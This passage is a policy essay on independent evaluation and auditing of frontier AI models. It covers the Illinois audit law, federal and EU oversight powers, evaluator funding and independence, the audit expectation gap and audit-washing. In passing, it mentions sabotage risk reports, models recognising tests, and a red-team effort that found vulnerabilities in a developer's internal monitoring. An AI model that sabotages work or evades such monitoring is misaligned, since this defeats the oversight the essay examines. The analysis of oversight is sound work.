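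The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this as a second task alongside the compliance check. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify a level of assurance, such as one of Brundage and colleagues' four AALs. There are no agreed criteria for auditing frontier AI, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have complied.

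#### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a joint business or a large consulting contract. The Act also has no list of banned services like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and does not require a new lead auditor after a few years.

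The developer must give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. It may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The legislature did not mention interviews with staff or tests of the developer's models, so an auditor would have to argue that these count as "materials" or negotiate for them.

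The Act's whistleblower protection also does not cover reports to the auditor. It bars a developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who volunteered the same information to the auditor would have to rely on some other law for protection, which could discourage the conversations an auditor most needs.

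#### The report and the penalties

The auditor's signed report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, recommend improvements and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

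DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The legislature exempted unredacted reports from public records requests, so it evidently thought officials might hold one. But officials have no routine way to check whether the redactions hide the most important findings. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, which would at least preserve it for a later lawsuit.

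Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the company's own framework. A critical audit report would give the Attorney General a reason to investigate but not itself trigger a penalty.

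$3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and negligible for the largest developers, who would probably worry more about customers and investors reading the report.

From January 2027, the Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only has to give details such as the company's address, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. A developer that files a correct statement could keep selling its model even after a very bad audit report.

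### Two federal proposals

Members of Congress have made two proposals for more frequent audits by licensed organisations. Neither was law in October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their list of US measures.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Enacted | Discussion draft, released in June | Bill, introduced in July |
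| Frequency of audits or assessments | Yearly | Every six months | Every six months |
| Who may carry them out | A third party that meets the Act's conditions | IVOs licensed by CAISI | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce |

The June draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This goes further than the protection for good-faith audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed, because it could also cover an auditor that was merely careless.

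The draft would also override some state laws on AI governance, possibly including Illinois's before the first audit there has taken place. Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if, among other conditions, the federal rules require audits and incident reports that are at least substantially equivalent.

The July bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards for assessors, while the June draft would have it license them. Either proposal would considerably change the centre's role, which is now to test models with the developers' agreement.

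Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill to Congress. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Evaluators rarely have evidence that strong. METR's November finding that Anthropic had "plausibly" crossed a threshold for faster AI research would fall far short of the bill's standard.

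### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model, and the Commission has been able to enforce the relevant rules since 2 August 2026. These rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

The Commission can proceed in several stages, set out in Articles 91 to 93 and 101.

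1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office may evaluate the model. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including access to source code.
3. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. They must be independent of AI developers.
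4. It may require the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It may fine a developer that refuses access or does not take the required measures. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" these measures, but it can fine developers that refuse. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, 500 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

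Experts appointed this way differ from METR or Apollo because the Commission chooses them and the developer risks a fine if it refuses them access. Like METR and Apollo, they cannot block a model. They report to the Commission, which decides what to do, and the developer can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission's power over a release is still weaker than the US Food and Drug Administration's power over a new drug. A developer does not need permission to put a model on the EU market, so people may already be using it when the Commission starts investigating. An order to withdraw a model does little good if its weights are already public, and it would not stop sales outside the EU.

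#### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models that pose systemic risk, in addition to testing those models internally.

A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to be safe under the code's criteria, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. For this search, the code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

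The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it could weaken the rule. A developer that offers unattractive terms might receive no suitable applications and then cite the shortage. Developers must explain to the AI Office why they used no outside evaluator, so the Office can look into such cases.

Developers must also give the AI Office any available reports from their outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. This may be the code's most important effect on evaluators. The developer still usually chooses them, but their findings can reach an authority that can restrict the model.

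### Evidence, not verdicts

Kalkar and colleagues would keep the evaluator's job and the regulator's job separate everywhere. They write that an IVO's findings should be "evidence, not verdicts". The IVO should report whether a system meets specified requirements, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers should decide what to do about it.

One reason is that the same model can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. For example, a company might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants. The screening may be the only use that needs an independent evaluation, so a single verdict on the model would not help much. Another reason is that evaluators have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. An expert can estimate how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but whether that help is tolerable is partly a political question.

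The European rules fit this principle well, because experts provide the evidence and the Commission can act on it. In the United States, the evidence often goes to officials who have very little power to act on it. The Illinois Attorney General can seek a fine, and CAISI can warn a developer. It is sensible to deny evaluators a veto, but unless someone else can block a model, the developer decides whether to release it.

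Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass an evaluation by withholding information. If the evaluator and the company disagree about access, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. Creating the arbitrator would require a new law, but evaluators could start reporting insufficient evidence more formally now.

#### The warning from credit ratings

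Kalkar and colleagues take their main warning about payment from the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid government-designated credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that could not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings. Investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

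In California's scheme, as in that system, the state designates the evaluators, and the companies they assess may choose and pay them. California and Illinois both forbid payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

The comparison has limits. A credit rating is a single grade that investors can use without reading the analysis behind it, whereas an Illinois audit report must describe its methods and any material deviations. Some AI evaluators, including METR, also refuse payment from developers. But if buyers and courts treat "verified by an IVO" as a grade, developers will have much the same reason to shop around as the banks did.

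#### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies should pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators. Their scheme has five main steps.

1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected work.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It works under the body that designates IVOs but has separate governance, and neither companies nor IVOs have a role in running it.
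3. Qualified IVOs bid by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. An independent committee makes the choice, looking at expertise and security before cost. The company may object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

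Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and testing fixes. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

Compulsory fees already support oversight in other fields. Listed US companies help fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

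A pooled fund would remove the evaluator's need to please a particular developer. It would also make every evaluator dependent on one administrator, which could favour familiar methods or give in to political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixed terms for the committee, published rules and yearly independent audits of the fund. These safeguards are reasonable but would require several new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe do not exist yet.

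### The case for waiting

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed even California's voluntary scheme. In its letter to McNerney, BSA (2026) argued that AI auditing is still developing and that methods vary with the system, the risk and the purpose of the audit. It added that a state that starts designating auditors now may favour particular methods before anyone knows whether they are the best.

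BSA also objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications. An applicant did not need a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts may trust an organisation more because the state has designated it, so California could lend credibility to poor evaluators. BSA preferred international standards, such as those from ISO, to separate rules in each state.

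Its third objection was that voluntary audits might become compulsory in practice, because companies would buy them to protect themselves in court. It called for the bill to make clear that declining an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final law rules out holding a company liable solely because it failed to meet one of the law's standards, but does not specify how a court should treat a company that never had an audit.

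BSA's members have an interest in lighter regulation, but independent researchers share some of its doubts about the standards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks. Most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems, so an auditor who applied them strictly could check the wrong things. Some of the new safety practices at frontier companies also do not fit established risk management, or may even undermine it.

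BSA instead proposes requiring companies to run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. The companies would face the same scientific uncertainty as an auditor, with no outsider to point out risks they had underestimated. Immature methods are therefore a better reason to limit what auditors may conclude than to let companies assess themselves.

The immaturity matters more for some claims than for others. Nobody can yet audit a claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe, because experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. But an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who reviewed the results and whether it protected the model's weights as its framework required. Illinois mostly asks for the second kind of check. Kalkar and colleagues suggest building on these checks by separating criteria that evaluators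 can already verify from those that lack reliable measurements, and adding requirements as methods improve.

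## How an evaluation comes to be mistaken for an approval

None of the evaluators described so far could approve or block a model, but someone who reads a system card or a news report can easily conclude that one did. Developers, evaluators, officials and journalists all add to the confusion, usually without writing anything false.

### Names in system cards

OpenAI had already released GPT-4o's text output when it worked with METR and Apollo Research to evaluate the model, so they could not have approved that release, even informally. But in the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with them "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks", which sounds as if both organisations had checked the model and found it fit for release.

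OpenAI used almost the same phrase a year later in its answers to a safety survey, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). In November 2025 OpenAI defined third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to" safety claims. The definition doesn't mention that an evaluator might find a claim false. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the evaluator's job is to verify or falsify the developer's claims.

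Leaving out evaluators' names would be worse, because readers could not look up their reports. But being credited in a report doesn't mean an evaluator controlled the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines documents from twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks for one of the joint tests and its staff co-authored the report, but the researchers found no record that it ran any of the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power and model access it needed were at most partly independent.

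The study did not cover private evaluators such as METR, but they are in a similar position when they design their own tests and depend on a developer for access.

### Silence

An evaluator may publish nothing because it found nothing, or because it isn't allowed to disclose what it found. METR, for example, tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, as it explained in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, so its silence about them should not have reassured anyone.

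OpenAI's November 2025 post links to three reports that evaluators published after the company reviewed them: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo's on an earlier model, o1. These reports show that OpenAI lets evaluators publish, but a reader would need a list of every evaluation started to know whether any reports are missing.

Apollo Research has made its silence about its work at OpenAI easier to interpret. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces the work before there are any results, and states that Apollo may publicly explain the work's conditions and limits. Apollo has also promised two reports, so if only one appears, people will know to ask about the other.

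### One test, one model

When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November 2026, ITPro wrote that they would get access to its labs "to ensure its AI models are doing as they should". An evaluator can't ensure this. Each of the four is studying particular questions, in Transluce's case for six weeks, and OpenAI decides what to do about the answers.

Developers can also overstate a result. In September, Anthropic said METR's testing of Claude Opus 5.5 was consistent with Anthropic's own determination about the pace of AI research, although METR had not tested that determination.

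Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives familiar reasons why even a good test of a finished model doesn't settle how risky it is: companies use models internally before release, their own procedures also affect the risk, and models can recognise tests. Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside developers, but the attack is strong evidence for it.

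### Auditors, evaluators, assessors

Accounts differ on what the White House accord of September 2026 requires. The Associated Press reported that it covers an external auditor. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". ITPro quotes OpenAI as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls", and the Spanish-language news site Infobae wrote of independent reviews.

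A company that hired only an evaluator would have kept the promise as Anthropic describes it, but perhaps not as the Associated Press does.

AI researchers also use "audit" to mean something different. METR lists "pilot alignment audit results" among the evidence for Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. In an alignment audit, researchers probe a model for unwanted goals or behaviour. A developer's own staff can do this, and it doesn't produce an opinion on the company.

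Readers also can't tell from an evaluator's name what kind of work it did. Within two weeks in March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and an account of one METR employee's three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. The employee found several new vulnerabilities. The review critiqued an argument, while the employee's work was closer to a security test.

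Evaluators can sound like auditors partly because some of them deliberately borrow auditors' methods. Apollo, for example, based many of its principles for embedded evaluation on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

### The autumn agreements in the news

Several headlines described the agreements of October and November 2026 accurately. CNA called METR an "outside evaluator". 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, calls METR a third-party evaluation organisation and reports that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of its risk analysis. *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*, from Uruguay's El Observador, also uses "external evaluators". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) avoids labelling METR's role by mentioning only access. The exception is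 *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, from the Russian site The Geek, which reports that OpenAI will give "independent auditors" access to its models.

These examples are too few to show how common each mistake is, but the wording of some headlines and articles, translated here where necessary, differs from the terms in revealing ways.

| Outlet | Wording | Terms |
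|---|---|---|
| Infobae | METR will "audit" Anthropic's models and safety practices | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices, but nobody has set audit criteria |
| The Geek | "Independent auditors" will check OpenAI's models for sabotage | Apollo assesses four claims, with no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough |
| EconoTimes | Anthropic can require "redactions of certain sensitive findings" | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories but can't veto findings |
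| El Observador | OpenAI has agreed not to withhold unfavourable information | OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but can withhold information for other reasons |

Infobae and The Geek use the word "audit" incorrectly, but they get the facts right, including the limits on redaction. Only someone who reads no further than that word is likely to be misled.

EconoTimes came close to making the opposite mistake of treating a limited right to redact as a veto over findings. Suppose METR found that Anthropic's monitoring had missed a serious incident involving a customer. Anthropic could make METR remove the customer's data, but METR could still publish the finding. In practice the difference can be small, because others can't easily check a finding without its evidence.

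El Observador overstated OpenAI's promise. OpenAI may still withhold an unfavourable fact if it is also a trade secret. The newspaper also described earlier tests of finished models as audits, although METR had expressly declined to call its own early work that.

Reporters have difficulty describing these agreements because the terms differ even between the same two organisations. Anthropic could have blocked METR's May 2026 review but can't block the work of METR's embedded team. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The word "veto" is therefore accurate for only some of Anthropic's agreements.

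Critics can also understate an evaluator's independence. Transluce has at least some independence because it takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. Mother Jones argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and the limits it describes are real.

Security experts disagreed about METR's team at Anthropic partly because they compared it with different things. Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag that six people could not audit a frontier lab. He drew on security audits in which whatever the auditors didn't reach was "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight and transparency" that people had wanted. METR had not promised the audit that Krell measured it against, and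 it has been wary of calling its own work oversight, as Strand did.

### The expectation gap

Accountants have had this problem for decades. The public tends to expect auditors to find every fraud and warn of every coming bankruptcy, but auditors undertake much less. Researchers call this difference the "expectation gap".

In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, Brenda Porter (1993) surveyed auditors in New Zealand and groups with an interest in their work. She asked what auditors' duties were, what they should be and how well auditors performed them, then divided the gap between expectations and performance into three parts. About 34% came from unreasonable expectations. Half came from duties that people could reasonably expect but that the law and professional standards didn't impose. The remaining 16% came from auditors failing to do what the standards already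 required.

Her categories apply to AI, but her percentages don't, since company auditors have legal duties and a long history. Expecting METR to stop a release is unreasonable, because it has no power to do so. Expecting an evaluator to warn the public about a serious danger is reasonable, but its contract may forbid this. If an evaluator promised to test a model thoroughly and then didn't, that would be poor performance.

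Explaining evaluations better to the public can correct only unreasonable expectations. If an evaluator is not allowed to issue a warning, its contract needs to change.

Explanations may not even work well for the first kind. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) reports an experiment in Germany with auditors, financial analysts and students. Some participants read a full audit report, which explained what the auditor and the company's managers were each responsible for. Others read only the auditor's opinion. The explanations did not narrow the gap between what auditors and the other participants believed about the auditor's responsibilities.

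This suggests that a disclaimer may not solve the problem. However, many readers of system cards are new to the subject and may have weaker preconceptions about evaluators than financial analysts have about auditors. Someone could test this cheaply by showing people the same system card with and without the evaluator's name, and with and without a plain statement that the developer alone decided to release the model.

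### Audit-washing

The expectation gap can arise even when everyone is honest. "Audit-washing" is when a company benefits from the misunderstanding by using a weak or narrow audit to look responsible. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) argued that audits without clear standards can give false assurance and even help excuse the harms they were meant to prevent. They wanted rules to specify who carries out an audit, what it covers, why it is done and how. Their policy paper doesn't measure how often audit-washing happens.

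HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, is a well-known case. Alex Engler (2021), in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable*, compared the company's announcement about an outside audit with the audit itself. He concluded that the audit didn't support the claim that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit covered one specific use and did not examine the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had objected to.

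Engler's example also applies to frontier AI, where a developer could cite a sound test of one danger as if it covered the others. It would be unfair to accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of audit-washing just for naming their evaluators, especially since both have published restrictions they could have kept quiet. The accusation would be fairer if a developer knew that people had misunderstood a narrow test and kept advertising it.

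*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined employers' compliance after New York City began to require bias audits of some automated hiring tools. The study's 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Because the law gives employers much discretion over whether their tools are covered, the researchers could not tell whether the other employers were breaking it.

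A missing report on an AI model is just as hard to interpret when testing is voluntary. The problem should be smaller under the Illinois law, which covers only a few very large developers, defined by computing power and revenue. People will be able to notice if one of them publishes no audit summary.

### Was METR's 2025 review an audit?

METR calls its October 2025 work on Anthropic's sabotage report "an external review". Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. Both sides know what METR did, so the difference is more than careless wording. METR's president, Chris Painter, and two of his colleagues are listed as authors on the Brundage paper, though a note says that authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

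METR's review meets much of ISO's definition of an audit, including the requirement for a systematic, independent and documented process. METR had no responsibility for the risk report, and it examined internal documents and questioned staff. It assessed the reasoning and the information provided for 16 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two.

The review also meets most of the IAASB's requirements for an assurance engagement. METR was the practitioner, Anthropic was responsible for the risk report, and the public could use the result. METR gave a clear written conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic's changes to its report during the review wouldn't disqualify the review, since financial auditors routinely ask a company to correct its accounts before they sign an opinion.

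The IAASB would not accept the review's criteria, because different practitioners could not apply them with reasonably consistent results. METR called Anthropic's reasoning "sufficient" if it found no problems or only minor ones that were unlikely to affect the main conclusion. That is a sensible way to grade an argument, but another expert could easily set a different threshold. Nobody had specified how small a risk must be to count as "very low", or how much evidence the claim needed.

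The word "audit" is also a problem at AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as limited assurance. When accountants give limited assurance on a company's accounts, they call the work a "review" and reserve "audit" for reasonable assurance. By that convention, METR's label suits AAL-1 better than "audit" does.

METR's conclusion would still have been too strong for an accountant's review. METR stated positively that it agreed the risk was low, whereas an accountant who had done only limited work would have written that nothing had come to their attention to suggest otherwise.

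"External review" is therefore the better name, as long as readers don't confuse it with an accountant's review. Brundage and colleagues do have a good reason to use "audit". They call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI" and place it at the bottom of their scale, which shows developers how much further an audit could go. But a journalist who shortens "AAL-1 audit" to "audit" removes the part that indicates how little assurance it provides.

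### What a clear public statement should contain

A developer that names an evaluator could prevent much of this confusion by putting a short statement beside the result. The evaluator should publish the same information. Good examples of most parts of such a statement already exist.

- **The version tested.** The statement should identify the version and explain whether it is the one the developer released. ARC's tests of GPT-4 show why this matters.
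- **The claim and the access.** OpenAI itself recommends that reports specify which claim a test was designed to support. Readers also need to know whether the evaluator could only query the model or could also fine-tune it, read internal records and interview staff.
- **The time.** METR put the exact dates of its assessment at the top of the *Frontier Risk Report*.
- **Who paid.** This includes free computing power as well as fees. Transluce disclosed both when it announced its work at OpenAI.
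- **Who reviewed the text.** The statement should specify whether the developer could block publication or only request redactions, and whether any redaction affected the conclusions. METR put a one-sentence summary of redactions next to the dates in the *Frontier Risk Report*.
- **What the evaluator did not test.** In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. Without that sentence, readers might have assumed that METR approved of the omission.
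- **Who decided on the release.** Developers may think this is too obvious to mention, but it is the fact that people most often get wrong.

Transluce plans to use AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 covers technical access, computing power, time, and the evaluator's freedom to choose its scope and methods and to present its findings. Brundage and colleagues would add what makes a conclusion stop being valid, such as a major change to the model.

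For an invented model, the whole statement could be this short:

> The evaluator tested version 3 of the model from 4 to 15 May. The developer released version 5 on 1 June. The evaluator could query the model and read its reasoning, but could not fine-tune it or interview staff. It tested whether the model could break into small computer networks. It did not test biological risks or examine how the developer's own staff use the model. The developer paid no fee but provided free use of the model. The developer also reviewed this text for confidential information and removed one passage, which did not affect the conclusions. These results apply only to version 3. The developer alone decided to release the model and did not ask the evaluator to approve it.
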